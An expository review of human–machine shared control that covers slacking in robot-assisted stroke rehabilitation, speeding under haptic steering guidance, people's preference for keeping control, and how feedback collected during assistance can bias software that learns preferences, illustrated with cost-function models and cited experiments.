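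The same reasoning suggests how to prevent slacking. If a robot adds force after every error and never withdraws it, the error and the patient's effort both fall to zero. Emken, Benitez and Reinkensmeyer therefore also derived the robot's rule from a cost function, which weighs error against the robot's own force. After each movement, the rule multiplies the robot's force by a factor smaller than the person's *f*, so the robot's help fades faster than the person's effort. If the robot's cost function in the example weights error and force equally, the patient settles at 0.67 and the robot at 0.17, the same values as the Nash equilibrium in the earlier steering example.

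According to *Review of control strategies for robotic movement training after neurologic injury*, stroke patients let one adaptive robot take over most of the work of lifting their arm. When engineers made the robot's force fade while errors were small, the patients worked harder, and their errors grew only a little. *Optimizing Compliant Model Based Robotic Assistance to Promote Neurorehabilitation* reports the original tests, which used an arm exoskeleton called Pneu-WREX.

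### Effort cost or forgetting?

These results fit the model, but they don't establish that a cost on effort causes the decline. Emken, Benítez Iglesias and colleagues tested their equation on people walking while a robot disturbed their steps. The fitted coefficients fell within the range that minimising error and effort requires. The equation also held when the robot repeated the same force or varied its strength. However, these forces hindered walking, so the tests showed how people learn to overcome a disturbance, not how they respond to help.

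A value of *f* below 1 could also mean that people partly forget the force they used last time. Hirashima and Nozaki (2012), in *Learning with Slight Forgetting Optimizes Sensorimotor Transformation in Redundant Motor Systems*, discuss evidence that this forgetting itself helps keep effort low. If so, someone whose objective includes no effort cost could still behave as if it did. Varying the pause between movements might separate the two explanations, because a longer pause should make memory fade more but should not raise the cost of producing a given force.

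*Neuromotor recovery from stroke* (Casadio, Tamagnone and colleagues, 2013) presents a model of recovery that treats memory and slacking separately. It fits the model to data from nine stroke survivors over ten sessions with a robot. Greater assistance went with a significant loss of voluntary effort only in the least impaired patients. Perhaps the others had too little voluntary effort to begin with for a loss to show. The result also means a single rate of slacking can't describe everyone.

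### Distracted patients and a beep

*Effect of visual distraction and auditory feedback on patient effort* (Secoli, Milot and colleagues, 2011) examines how attention affects slacking. Stroke survivors wore the Pneu-WREX robot on their weaker arm and moved that arm from side to side to follow a dot on a screen, for two minutes in each condition. The robot adapted to each person and gradually reduced its help when errors were small. The researchers inferred effort by comparing the robot's lifting force with the force it needed when the person let the arm go limp.

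In the basic task, the 13 participants analysed held up about half the weight of their arm. The researchers then added a second task, in which people had to click a mouse with their other hand when certain symbols appeared in the corners of the screen. The robot's lifting force rose by about a quarter of the arm's weight, which means people roughly halved their effort, and their vertical tracking error doubled.

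In a third condition, the computer also beeped, and the beeps came faster as the error grew. Effort and error returned almost to their original levels. People clicked about as accurately with the sound (63% correct) as without it (65%), so they had not simply moved their attention from one task to the other.

In the model above, a patient who has settled applies a force equal to *q*/*r* times the error. If the force halves while the error doubles, *q*/*r* therefore appears to fall to a quarter of its former size. Distraction could produce the same drop without changing the weights. If the patient notices only a share *p* of the error, the rule becomes uᵢ₊₁ = f·uᵢ + g·p·eᵢ, and the force settles at p·q/r times the error. For a given error, a patient who notices a quarter of it therefore settles at the same force as one who notices all of it but cares a quarter as much.

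The sound makes the attention explanation more likely, because it gave people information about the error that they could have missed while distracted. But it also raised effort when nothing distracted them, with no significant change in error. People watching the dot move sideways may have overlooked some of the vertical error. The beeping may also have been unpleasant and people worked to slow it down, in which case the sound added a new cost to error. Comparing a harsh sound with a pleasant one that carried the same information would help to decide between these explanations. If only the information mattered, both sounds should raise effort equally.

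Secoli and colleagues suggest that controlling an impaired arm is more demanding and makes people more prone to slack when distracted. Distraction did not significantly affect their comparison group of 13 people without a stroke and five stroke patients using their stronger arm. But the people without a stroke were 27 years old on average, compared with 56 for the patients. The effect of distraction did not differ significantly between stroke patients' weaker and stronger arms, though only five patients used the stronger arm.

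### Help that lowers or raises motivation

Slacking might also involve a real change in what patients want. Balasubramanian (2026), in *A structural causal model for robot-assisted upper-limb neurorehabilitation*, proposes that more help makes the exercise less challenging, too little challenge reduces motivation, and lower motivation reduces voluntary movement. In a cost function, a loss of motivation could appear as a lower weight on error, which would change the effective objective.

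Balasubramanian presents the links as hypotheses that researchers still need to test together, although separate studies support some of them. Researchers could test this account against the fixed-weight model by taking the robot away. If only the error had changed, patients should return to their old level of effort as they notice their mistakes. If they had lost motivation, they should settle at a lower level of effort and tolerate larger errors than before, until their motivation recovered.

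Help can also motivate people. Reinkensmeyer, who worked on both of the 2007 papers and on the distraction study, reports that physical assistance lets patients succeed more often and makes them feel more competent. He still regards preventing slacking as essential. He knows of only two clinical trials in which robotic therapy did significantly worse than the alternative. One used an early version of the Lokomat, a robot that moves patients' legs on a treadmill, with no active measures against slacking. But the trial compared whole therapies, so it can't show that slacking caused the difference.

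Some patients don't slack when a robot helps them. Koopman, van Asseldonk and van der Kooij (2013), in *Selective control of gait subtasks in robotic gait training*, tested a robot that helped people lift their feet while walking. They used catch trials, in which the support disappears without warning, so anyone who relied on it should lift the foot less. Neither the six stroke survivors nor the 12 healthy people showed this drop. The robot adapted its support to each person, which may have prevented slacking, but patients may also have had too little time with it to start.

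Leconte and Ronsse (2016), in *Performance-based robotic assistance during rhythmic arm exercises*, likewise saw no slacking in two stroke patients who drew circles with a robot's help. Both mainly used assistance that smoothed the movement and on average did no mechanical work for them, so it gave them little opportunity to save effort.

### Drivers who turn guidance into speed

In most steering experiments, including those described so far, the researchers fixed the pace, so participants couldn't use better control to go faster, as drivers on a real road can. Traffic researchers call it behavioural adaptation when people act differently after a safety or assistance system is added. *Does haptic steering guidance instigate speeding?* (Melman, de Winter and Abbink, 2017) cites a study in which taxis with anti-lock brakes followed other cars more closely than taxis without them.

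To find out whether haptic guidance has a similar effect, the researchers let 24 people choose their own speed in a driving simulator. The road was nearly 14 km long, and the lane left only 20 cm on each side of the car. Cones marked the lane's edges, and a red dot appeared whenever the car hit one. They asked people to drive as they normally would and hit as few cones as possible, but gave no advice about speed.

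Everyone drove without guidance and with three kinds of guidance, after about six minutes of practice with each. Continuous guidance always steered towards the middle of the lane. Fading guidance did the same up to 125 km/h, then weakened until it disappeared at 130 km/h. Boundary guidance acted only when the car was about to leave the lane.

| | No guidance | Continuous | Fading | Boundary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
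| Mean speed (km/h) | 105.7 | 113.3 | 106.4 | 108.3 |
| Time off the road | 7.2% | 3.4% | 3.3% | 3.9% |
| Median time to line crossing (seconds) | 1.3 | 1.9 | 2.1 | 1.4 |
| Reported workload (0–100) | 48 | 33 | 33 | 42 |
| Driver's torque (newton metres) | 0.75 | 0.76 | 0.72 | 0.75 |

With continuous guidance, people drove 7% faster but still spent half as much time off the road. Their time to line crossing, which is how long the car would take to leave the lane if the driver stopped correcting, was also longer, so they had a larger safety margin. They used only part of the added safety to save time.

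Drivers applied about as much torque with guidance as without it, although the guidance made the task feel much easier. One possible reason is that driving faster takes more force. Among people driving without guidance, those who drove faster also applied more torque. Drivers with fading guidance, who mostly received the same help but drove more slowly, applied significantly less torque than those with continuous guidance. The guidance may have saved some force that drivers then used to go faster.

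The extra speed can be dangerous when the guidance can't keep the car in its lane. Melman and colleagues ended the route with a bend that nobody could take faster than about 125 km/h. The two largest departures from the lane, 1.4 and 0.6 metres, were by drivers with continuous guidance who entered the bend at 135 and 117 km/h. But lane keeping in the bend did not differ significantly between the four conditions, so the experiment does not show that guidance made this bend more dangerous overall.

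### What stopped drivers from speeding

Fading guidance gave drivers the same help as continuous guidance 95% of the time, yet they drove at about the same mean speed as they did without assistance. Fourteen of the 24 drivers never reached 125 km/h during the measured drive, so they didn't feel the help weaken. They knew it would weaken because the researchers had explained the system and had them exceed 130 km/h while practicing. Melman and colleagues conclude that expecting to lose help was enough to slow people down.

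Drivers with fixed preferences should avoid speeds at which the help disappears, which explains only part of the difference. With continuous guidance, people spent about 24% of the time above 125 km/h. Cutting those speeds to 125 would lower the overall mean by 7 km/h only if they had averaged about 154 km/h, in a car with a top speed of 160. More likely, drivers kept a margin below the threshold, or took it as a hint about how fast the researchers thought they should go.

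The evidence for boundary guidance is weaker. Drivers were not significantly faster with it than without guidance, which Melman and colleagues count as a success, but they were also not significantly slower than with continuous guidance. Boundary guidance was also inactive 84% of the time and did not significantly reduce reported workload, so drivers may have had less spare capacity to use for driving faster.

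An earlier experiment by Mars and colleagues found no significant effect of continuous guidance on speed. It compared 12 people who had guidance with 12 who didn't, while Melman and colleagues compared the same drivers with and without it. If speeds varied as much between people as in the later experiment, the two groups' speeds would have had to differ by about 11 km/h to be significantly different. The earlier study could easily have missed a rise of 7 km/h. Its drivers also had a wider road and no red dots to show how much the guidance helped, so they may have noticed less of the benefit.

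This fits a broader pattern described by Melman and colleagues: drivers adapt more to systems they can notice, such as a night-vision display, than to less noticeable ones, such as electronic stability control. A driver who doesn't know a car has become safer has no reason to drive it differently.

### How fixed preferences can produce faster driving

Suppose a driver values a speed *v* at *bv* and minds the risk of driving at that speed by *cmv²*. The weight *c* says how much the driver cares about risk, and *m* says how risky a given speed is in this car on this road. The driver chooses the speed that maximises

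b·v − c·m·v²

which is v = b/(2cm). If guidance reduces *m* by 10%, the best speed rises by 11%, with *b* and *c* unchanged.

The risk *mv²* also rises by 11% in this model, whereas Melman's drivers spent less time off the road when they sped up. A model that includes a cost of time fits that pattern better. If each kilometre costs the driver *k*/*v* for the time it takes plus *cmv²* for the risk, the best speed is the cube root of *k*/(2*cm*). A 10% fall in *m* then raises speed by 3.6% and lowers risk by 3.5%. The cost per minute stays the same, but speeding up saves less time the faster the driver is already going.

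Other theories hold that drivers adjust their speed to keep some quantity constant. In Gerald Wilde's theory of risk homeostasis, that quantity is the level of risk they experience. Ray Fuller proposed that drivers keep the difficulty of the task constant, and others have proposed safety margins such as time to line crossing. For a 10% fall in *m*, the models make these predictions:

| How the driver chooses a speed | Change in speed | Change in risk | Fall in *m* needed for a 7% rise in speed |
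|---|---|---|---|
| Values each extra km/h equally | +11% | +11% | 7% |
| Minimises the cost of time and risk | +3.6% | −3.5% | 19% |
| Keeps risk constant | +5.4% | 0 | 13% |

All three can explain the rise in speed that Melman and colleagues observed, given a suitable fall in *m*, so speed alone can't distinguish them. In all three, the driver's objective stays fixed, even if that objective is to keep risk at the same level.

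### Do drivers keep anything constant?

*What determines drivers' speed?* (Melman, Abbink and colleagues, 2018) tested the three theories in one experiment that repeated the main ideas of three well-known studies. Twenty-four people drove in a simulator without guidance, on lanes between 2.0 and 3.6 metres wide. Each person drove once at a speed of their choice, once at a fixed 90 km/h and once at a fixed 130 km/h.

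If drivers adjust their speed to keep some quantity constant, that quantity should change with lane width when speed is fixed and stay level when drivers choose their own speed. The researchers measured experienced risk by skin conductance, which rises with tension, and difficulty by asking drivers every 20 seconds how much effort the driving took.

| | Own speed, narrowest lane | Own speed, widest lane | 130 km/h, narrowest lane | 130 km/h, widest lane |
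|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed (km/h) | 92 | 148 | 130 | 130 |
| Skin conductance (microsiemens) | 7.4 | 7.7 | 7.6 | 7.4 |
| Reported effort (0–10) | 7.0 | 2.3 | 7.8 | 1.4 |
| Time to line crossing (seconds) | 1.2 | 3.0 | 0.7 | 3.5 |
| Steering reversals per second | 0.79 | 0.61 | 0.93 | 0.50 |

People drove much faster on wider lanes, but none of the three theories explained this well. Skin conductance stayed level across lane widths whether or not people could choose their speed, so it may be a poor measure of risk in a simulator, where nobody can get hurt. Reported effort and time to line crossing changed strongly with lane width even when people could adjust their speed. To have the same safety margin on the widest lanes as on the narrowest, they would have had to drive at 350 to 800 km/h.

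Drivers on a wider lane went faster, reported less effort and kept a larger safety margin. We would expect this pattern if people trade off time against risk, using some of the extra width to go faster and the rest to make driving safer and easier. The 2017 results also count against the idea that drivers keep the task equally difficult, because drivers with continuous guidance reported much less workload even after speeding up.

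Melman and colleagues found that the best match was the rate of steering reversals, which is how often the driver switches the direction they are turning the wheel. This rate varied less when people chose their own speed than when the speed was fixed. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match to both requirements and 0 is no better than chance, it scored 0.43, compared with 0.17 for time to line crossing, 0.06 for reported effort and 0.01 for skin conductance. But drivers did not keep this rate constant when they had help. In the 2017 experiment, it fell 30% with continuous guidance, from 0.73 to 0.51 per second.

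A better test would vary how much people gain by arriving early while keeping the car and road the same. As that gain rises, drivers who trade time against risk should speed up and accept more risk, while those who aim for a constant level of risk should not, unless the reward also changes that level.

To test whether guidance changes the weights themselves, researchers could have people drive at several fixed speeds with and without guidance and rate the risk each time. These ratings would give *m* as the drivers perceive it. Researchers could then estimate the weight on risk relative to time from the speeds people choose without guidance, and use it to predict the speeds they choose with guidance. If people drove faster than predicted even after learning what the system could do, that would be evidence that they had come to care less about risk or more about time.

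## Do people want from a partner what they want from themselves?

A person may care about who does a task as well as how well it goes. Someone who enjoys steering might rather drift a little than have a motor hold the line perfectly, while someone else might gladly let the motor do everything. These preferences, like a dislike of a wheel that pushes back, stay hidden while a person steers alone, but they can change the person's behaviour once a motor shares control.

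### A cost for the machine's part

The single steering correction from earlier needs one more term to show this:

J = q(e − uH − uA)² + r·uH² + w·uA²

The new weight, *w*, says how much the person minds the machine's torque, and it is negative for someone who likes being helped.

Suppose the machine always removes a fixed share *a* of the error. The person can't influence uA, so *w* has no effect on their torque. With *q* at 4 and *r* at 1, they supply 0.8(1 − a)e whether they love the motor or hate it. The weight matters only if they can choose the setting. Their lowest possible cost at each setting is

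c·(1 − a)²·e² + w·a²·e², where c = qr/(q + r)

If *w* is positive, this is smallest when a = c/(c + w). Here *c* is 0.8, so someone with a *w* of 0.8 wants the machine to do half the correction, and someone with a *w* of zero wants it to do all of it. A researcher can therefore estimate *w* from the settings people choose, but not from the torque they apply at a setting someone else chose.

The weight does affect torque if the machine responds to the person. Suppose it removes half of whatever error the person leaves, and the person knows this:

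| Weight *w* | Person's torque | Machine's torque | Error left | *q* inferred without *w* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50e | 0.25e | 0.25e | 4 |
| 4 | 0.67e | 0.17e | 0.17e | 8 |
| 12 | 0.80e | 0.10e | 0.10e | 16 |

The person in the last row pushes exactly as hard as they would alone, because they want to keep the machine from doing much. An analyst who models the machine correctly but leaves out *w* will conclude that the person cares four times as much about accuracy as they did alone. In the middle row, an analyst who leaves out *w* and wrongly assumes a Nash equilibrium will still infer the correct *q* of 4, because the two mistakes cancel out.

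### Passengers who want a more careful driver

If people cared only about the result, they should want an automated car to drive as they do. *Do You Want Your Autonomous Car To Drive Like You?* (Basu, Yang and colleagues, 2018) tested this with 15 students, who each drove a 9.6-mile route in a simulator. The students later returned as passengers and experienced some of the same manoeuvres in four styles: their own, an aggressive one, a defensive one and another student's. They did not know that one style was their own, and the researchers disguised it by changing the scenery and smoothing the recordings. The researchers also scored how defensive each style was, using measures such as the distance to the car in front and the speed in turns.

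On average, the students preferred a significantly more defensive style than their own. Nine of the 15 preferred a different style on at least one of the four test manoeuvres. The other six rated their own style highest or joint highest on all four.

The driving styles offered to the students may have produced part of this result. On a scale where zero is the average student, the aggressive car scored −0.89 on the second manoeuvre and the defensive car 1.33, so even random choices would have leaned towards defensive driving. On the first manoeuvre, both cars scored below zero, and the average choice was more aggressive than the students' own driving. The third manoeuvre, a stop at a traffic light and a left turn, is better evidence. Random choices would have leaned towards aggressive driving there, yet students preferred a significantly more defensive style than their own. The main significance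 test also treated each student's answers on the four manoeuvres as independent, which overstates the evidence from 15 people.

Basu and colleagues also asked students which driving style was most like their own. Students usually picked the style they preferred, and the defensiveness of the two styles had a correlation of 0.86. The correlation between the style they thought was theirs and their actual style was only 0.40. Depending on the manoeuvre, 46% to 67% of students failed to identify their own driving.

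These students may want the same careful driving from themselves and from a car, but drive less carefully than they intend. In that case their objective doesn't depend on who is driving, and their own driving is a poor guide to it. Or they may have flattered themselves by assuming that the driving they liked was theirs. A passenger may also want a larger safety margin because they can't tell what the car is about to do. But drivers with steering guidance, who kept their hands on the wheel, went faster, so it may matter whether a person can still intervene. Researchers could test some of these explanations by showing everyone the same recorded drive and telling half that they were driving and half that a car was.

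Trust seems to matter too. Sajednia, Akash and colleagues, in *Investigating Users' Preferences in Adaptive Driving Styles for Level 2 Driving Automation*, studied simulated cars that handle steering and speed while the driver supervises. They say the preferred style depends on the person's trust in the car and on the driving situation. This suggests that some of the caution passengers want comes from doubts about the car, although the study didn't replicate the comparison with people's own driving.

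### People who choose their own level of help

Letting people set the assistance level should reveal *w* more directly. In *Human-in-the-Loop Optimization of Shared Autonomy in Assistive Robotics* (Gopinath, Jain and Argall, 2016), 17 people, four of whom had spinal cord injuries, used a joystick to guide a robot arm to objects on a table. The arm carried out a blend of the person's command and the robot's, and the robot's share grew with its confidence about which object the person wanted. People first tried the arm with no help and at three fixed levels of help. Then, once for each of two tasks, they told an operator to give more or less help until they were satisfied.

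In seven of the 34 rounds, people settled on a setting that made them slower than maximum assistance did, by at least one standard error. Gopinath and colleagues conclude that people were minimising something more complex than time or effort. But each average came from about three trials, and if the two settings had been equally fast, chance alone would have produced a gap that large in about seven rounds.

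The changes between the first and second task are more convincing. In the second task, uninjured people reduced the assistance even though their performance got worse, while people with spinal cord injuries increased it and got faster. The two groups need not differ in how much they mind the robot acting. If using the joystick takes an injured person four times as much effort, so that *r* is 4, then *c* is 2. With the same *w* of 0.8, they will want the robot to do 71% of the work instead of 50%. But only four participants were injured, so it is hard to say how general the difference is. The uninjured people may also have reduced the assistance because they overestimated how much they had improved.

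Other studies have found that better performance doesn't always make people more satisfied. *Learning Arbitration for Shared Autonomy by Hindsight Data Aggregation* (Oh, Toussaint and Mainprice, 2019) reports that users in a study by Javdani and colleagues preferred a simple blend of commands to a method that performed better, and wanted to keep as much control as possible. Gopinath and colleagues cite an experiment in which users tolerated losing control only when performance improved significantly. A positive *w* predicts this kind of trade-off.

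But people may also resist help because the help is wrong. Oh and colleagues had eight people move a virtual gripper with hand gestures, with and without assistance. The assistance made them faster in an open space. When obstacles forced them to take curved routes, the software often predicted the wrong target, and people had to work against it. They were then slightly slower with assistance than without. People who have had to work against the software might ask for less assistance next time, even if they don't mind who moves the gripper.

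### Who moves and who decides

Psychologists use the term "sense of agency" for the feeling of causing one's own actions and their effects. Dennler, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Improving through Interaction*, cite evidence that people can feel a loss of agency when a fully autonomous robot assists them physically. To preserve it, researchers have let people personalise robots that help them eat, reach for things or take objects handed to them. The robot still performs the movement, but the person influences how it moves. If this is enough to restore the sense of agency, the extra term in the cost function should depend on who decides how the robot moves, which the machine's torque measures poorly.

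A recent experiment fits this idea. In *Assisting for Open-Ended Tasks*, Fu, Xu and colleagues (2026) had 12 people use a robot arm to do household tasks, both by direct joystick control and with each of three assistants. Eleven liked the researchers' own assistant best, and one preferred direct control. With the researchers' assistant, people completed about as many tasks as they did with direct control, in about the same time, but spent less of that time operating the joystick. They seem to have been happy to let the robot do some of the moving.

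This is evidence that people don't generally want to do everything themselves, but they may still want the final say. The assistant helped only when its confidence in the person's goal was fairly high, and its command then had a weight of just 0.1 in the blend. People could always override it, and they had full control of the gripper. They were less happy with the other two assistants, saying that one "often resisted their inputs" and that the other kept interrupting because it had predicted the wrong goal. Fu and colleagues also had people repeat one set of tasks three times with the favourite assistant, so its popularity may partly reflect extra practice.

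A small amount of influence may be enough to make people willing to use an algorithm. *Don't patronize me! An experiment on preferences for authorship* describes work by Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey in which people were unwilling to use algorithms that predicted far better than they did, unless they could slightly influence the prediction. A cost on the machine's share of the work would not explain this, since the algorithm still does nearly all of it.

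### What people pay to decide for themselves

Economists have measured how much money people will give up to keep control. In *The Control Premium* (Owens, Grossman and Fackler, 2014), people bet either that they would answer a quiz question correctly or that a partner would. Given what they believed about their own and their partner's chances, they would have maximised their expected earnings by betting on themselves 56.4% of the time, but they bet on themselves 64.9% of the time. The average person was willing to give up 8% to 15% of their expected earnings to keep control.

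Bobadilla-Suarez, Sunstein and Sharot (2017), in *The intrinsic value of choice*, replaced the human partner with algorithms. Fifty people repeatedly chose between two shapes, one of which was worth £10. No rule connected the shapes to the money, so people were right half the time and earned £5 per choice on average. They could then hand each choice to an algorithm with a stated success rate and a fee. Delegating would have earned them more than choosing on half the trials, but they delegated on only 29%. They typically became indifferent between choosing and delegating only when the algorithm would have earned them £8.15, so they were giving up £3.15 for control. When the wrong shape lost them £10 instead, they gave up £4.18.

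Overconfidence explains part of this, since people thought they were right 57% of the time. After correcting for that belief, Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues still estimated the price of control at £2.50 for gains and £3.53 for losses. People also judged fairly accurately how often they had made the better decision about delegating, which suggests they knew that control was costing them money. They actually lost less than these prices, about £0.70 per trial compared with the best possible delegation, because on many trials delegating wouldn't have earned them more.

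In both experiments, people could still doubt the partner. Freundt, Herz and Kopp (2026), in *Choosing (not) to choose*, designed a test in which such doubts shouldn't matter. They first adjusted two lotteries until each person was indifferent between them. They then offered a series of prices, some negative, for choosing between the two lotteries instead of leaving the choice to another participant. If the lotteries are equally good, even an incompetent delegate can do no harm. The model behind the test is

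value of choosing oneself = U + d − p

value of delegating = U

where *U* is the value of either lottery, *p* is the price of choosing and *d* is the value of being the one who decides. *U* cancels out, so the highest price a person will pay equals *d*. In another version, people could leave the choice to a coin toss instead of a person.

| | Another person decides | A coin toss decides |
|---|---|---|
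| Participants | 1,422 | 195 |
| Average price of control (points) | 67 | 33 |
| Would pay to choose | 53.8% | 46.7% |
| Would pay nothing either way | 19.1% | 22.1% |
| Would pay to delegate | 27.1% | 31.3% |

The average price of 67 points is about 5% of what a lottery was worth, but more than a quarter of people would pay to avoid choosing. A model that gives everyone the same positive weight on control would be wrong about those people.

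The price fell by half when a coin replaced the person, which suggests that people pay to decide partly because they dislike having someone else decide for them. Among the 97 people whose lottery choices were most consistent, the average price with the coin was no longer significantly above zero. Freundt and colleagues note that a dislike of random choices could also explain some of the results. They add that their method measures only the difference between choosing and delegating, so a positive *d* could mean that people enjoy deciding or that they dislike it when someone else does. Similarly, steering data might show that someone prefers less help without showing whether they enjoy steering or dislike the motor's help.

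### A lasting preference or a doubt about the partner?

If people refuse help only because they doubt the partner's competence, they should eventually accept it from a partner with a good record. Their beliefs about the partner would change while their objective stayed the same. If they want control for its own sake, they would still want it with a partner they knew to be perfect.

The lottery experiment is the best evidence for a lasting wish for control, since competence made no difference to the outcome. But it lasted a single session, and the average price was worth less than seven pence. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues found a much higher price, but they never showed people the results of their own or the algorithms' choices during the delegation task. Some people may not have believed the stated success rates, and experience might have changed their minds. The two experiments also used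 different tasks, so we can't use the gap between their prices to work out how much of the higher price was due to doubt.

With robots, doubt about the assistant's ability probably explains much of people's preference for keeping control. People complained about assistants that guessed wrongly or fought them, and nearly everyone preferred an assistant that stayed out of the way. Doubt is a weaker explanation for the uninjured users in Gopinath's experiment, who asked for less help after gaining experience with a system they rated as fairly accurate. Both doubt and the value people place on deciding are likely to play a part, in proportions that vary with the person and the task. Meemann found in *On the economic value of decision rights* that this value depends on the size of the stakes, the risk, and whether people face a gain or a loss, so a value measured with lotteries can't be assumed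 to apply to driving.

A longer experiment could test whether people limit a machine's help because they doubt it or because they want control for its own sake. Participants would reset their assistance level every day for several weeks, using a machine that rarely makes mistakes and seeing how well it performs. People who had only doubted the machine should gradually ask for as much help as it can give, while those who want control should settle on less. The experiment would also need to measure how well people do alone, because they may want less help as they become more skilled. Giving half of the participants a button that overrides the machine would show whether people want to do the work themselves or only to have the final say.

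## Does feedback collected during assistance mislead a preference learner?

Many assistants keep estimating what a person wants while they help. The person may push a robot onto a different path, take over for a few seconds, tell it to do something differently, or rate what it did. All of this feedback is a reaction to the machine's behaviour, which is easy to overlook when software uses the feedback to estimate the person's preferences.

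| Feedback | What software usually takes it to mean | How the machine's behaviour affects it |
|---|---|---|
| A push or correction | The new path is better than the planned one | The better the machine does, the less there is that is worth correcting |
| A takeover | The machine has just made a mistake | People who trust the machine wait longer |
| A spoken instruction | The change that the person wants | "Slower" means slower than the machine is going now |
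| A rating | How good the action was | People may compare the action with what the machine usually does |

### A loop that settles on the wrong answer

In the single steering correction from earlier, a person with *q* at 4 and *r* at 1 removes 0.8 of the error when steering alone. Suppose a machine records the person's torque, treats it as the response they would make alone, and supplies half of it next time. If the last recorded response was a share *k* of the error, the machine now supplies *k*/2. The person expects this help and corrects 0.8 of the remaining error, which is 0.8(1 − *k*/2).

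| Round | Machine's share *a* | Person's torque | Inferred *q* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.80e | 4 |
| 2 | 0.40 | 0.48e | 0.92 |
| 3 | 0.24 | 0.61e | 1.55 |
| 4 | 0.30 | 0.56e | 1.26 |
| 5 | 0.28 | 0.58e | 1.37 |
| Settled | 0.29 | 0.57e | 1.33 |

The estimate is right in the first round, before the machine starts helping, but falls to a third of the true value by the end. Dividing the person's torque by the remaining error would give 4 in every round, but the machine's calculation omits the machine's torque.

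An engineer who looked only at the settled system would see nothing wrong, because the person's response matches the predicted 0.57e every time. The estimate has stopped moving because it leads to exactly the amount of help that makes the person behave as estimated. Restarting from a different estimate wouldn't reveal the mistake either. Each round cuts the distance to the settled response by 60%, so every starting point leads to the same wrong value.

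If the machine supplies a share *s* of the inferred response and *r* is 1, the estimate settles at

q/(1 + s·q)

With *s* at 0.5, this value can't exceed 2, however much the person cares about accuracy. It is 1.33 for someone with a *q* of 4 and 1.78 for someone with a *q* of 16, so a fourfold difference between two people shrinks to a factor of about 1.3. The value also depends on the engineer's choice of *s*. For the person with a *q* of 4, it is 2 when *s* is 0.25 and 0.8 when *s* is 1. This dependence can't be seen in a system that always runs at one setting of *s*.

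### Pushes, words and silence

Methods that learn from pushes usually do take the machine's plan into account. One of them is QuickLAP, which Abi Nader, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *QuickLAP*, designed for robots that people correct by hand and by voice. It estimates a reward function, which is a cost function with the sign reversed, so higher scores are better. The robot plans the path ξR that scores best under its current weights, and the person's push changes this to ξH. For a person with weights θ, QuickLAP makes the probability of the push proportional to

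exp(θ·[Φ(ξH) − Φ(ξR)] − λ‖ξH − ξR‖²)

Φ lists the features of a path, such as how close it comes to traffic cones. The first term is how much the push improves the path, judged by the person's own weights. The second term makes large pushes less likely because they take effort.

The effort term doesn't contain θ, so it drops out when the software updates its estimate. Without speech, the update adds a multiple of the change in features to the old weights. Someone who pushes half as far because their arm is tired therefore changes the estimate about half as much, even if they want the same path.

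The update also gets no data when the person does nothing. Suppose stepping in has a fixed cost of 0.2, for noticing the problem and reaching for the handle, on top of the effort of pushing. If the robot misses the person's preferred path by *g*, then with *q* at 4 and *r* at 1, leaving it alone costs 4g² and correcting it costs 0.8g² + 0.2. The two are equal when *g* is 0.25, so the person doesn't correct smaller misses. A robot that learns only from corrections will stop improving once its misses are that small.

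If the person gets tired and the fixed cost rises to 0.8, they will tolerate misses of up to 0.5. Software that treats silence as approval would infer that they had become less demanding, as it would for someone who was looking out of the window or trusted the robot to correct itself.

Speech can clear up what a push was for. A driver who steers away from a cone also moves out of the middle of the lane, and the push alone doesn't show which of the two they wanted. In QuickLAP, one language model picks out the features that the person's words refer to, and another proposes a change in each weight, μ, and how confident to be in it. The software then updates each weight as follows:

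new weight = old weight + [σ²/(Λσ² + 1)]·ΔΦ + [1/(Λσ² + 1)]·μ

ΔΦ is the change in the feature caused by the push, σ² is the uncertainty about the words, and Λ sets how strongly the software favors the old weight. When Λ is 1 and the words are clear (σ² = 0.25), the push counts for 0.2 and the words for 0.8. If the words are vague (σ² = 4), the push counts for 0.8 and the words for 0.2.

QuickLAP treats a person's words as a description of the gap between what the person wants and the robot's current weights. This accounts for one effect of the robot's behaviour on feedback, since "slow down" means something different to a fast robot than to a slow one. But QuickLAP assumes that people can infer the robot's weights from its path, and that what they want stays the same during an interaction. It does not model how the robot's help affects a person's effort or attention.

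The user studies couldn't test these assumptions, because the researchers showed people the behaviour they were supposed to teach. In the larger study, 15 people corrected a simulated car with a steering wheel and their voice. QuickLAP's weights were significantly closer to the intended ones than those learned from pushes alone or by a version that left the pushes out of the update. People also found QuickLAP easier to understand than learning from pushes alone, though not significantly easier to use. In a smaller study, 12 experts corrected a robot arm, and adding speech again reduced the error. Both studies show that words help software recover a known goal, but neither tested whether it would recover a person's own goal after weeks of assistance.

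### Takeovers that come late

When someone takes over from a machine, the software learns what they did and when they decided to do it. Cai, Peng and Zhou (2025), in *Predictive Preference Learning from Human Interventions*, concentrate on what the person did. Once a second, their software predicts where a simulated car will go in the next ten steps if it repeats its current action, and draws the path on a screen. If the driver takes over, the software records that the driver's action was better than the car's, both at that moment and at the next few predicted positions. It then trains the car to minimise the sum of two averages:

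−log σ(β·[log π(a⁺) − log π(a⁻)]) and −log π(a⁺)

Here π(a) is the probability that the car chooses action *a*, a⁺ is the driver's action, a⁻ is the action the driver rejected, β is a constant, and σ converts any number into one between 0 and 1. The first average covers the predicted positions and falls as the car favours the driver's action over its own. The second average covers the positions where the driver was in control and falls as the car copies the driver.

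Using too few predicted positions leaves out the dangerous ones that the takeover prevented, while using too many applies the driver's action where they would have done something else. Four positions worked best for driving.

Five students with driving licences tested the method. After 10,000 steps, the cars reached their destination on 76% of new test drives, compared with 46% for the best earlier method. The students had to control the car for 29% of the training steps, compared with 49%.

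The method assumes that drivers follow a fixed rule and always know the best action, so it doesn't account for the car's effect on them. If drivers take over less often because they have come to trust the car, the software receives fewer corrections. The display may also have influenced them. It drew the predicted path in green when it was safe and in red when it led to a collision, so drivers who relied on the colours were partly repeating the software's judgement. Test drives without a driver can show whether a car crashes, but Cai and colleagues didn't measure whether the cars had learned how these students liked to drive.

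*Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions* (Zhu, Meger and Dudek, 2026) comes closest to modelling the effect of trust. In its model, a supervisor adds up the machine's recent errors and takes over when the total exceeds a threshold. The threshold is higher for supervisors who are distracted or have come to trust the machine, but the cost of each error stays the same. A late takeover therefore doesn't necessarily mean the supervisor minds errors less.

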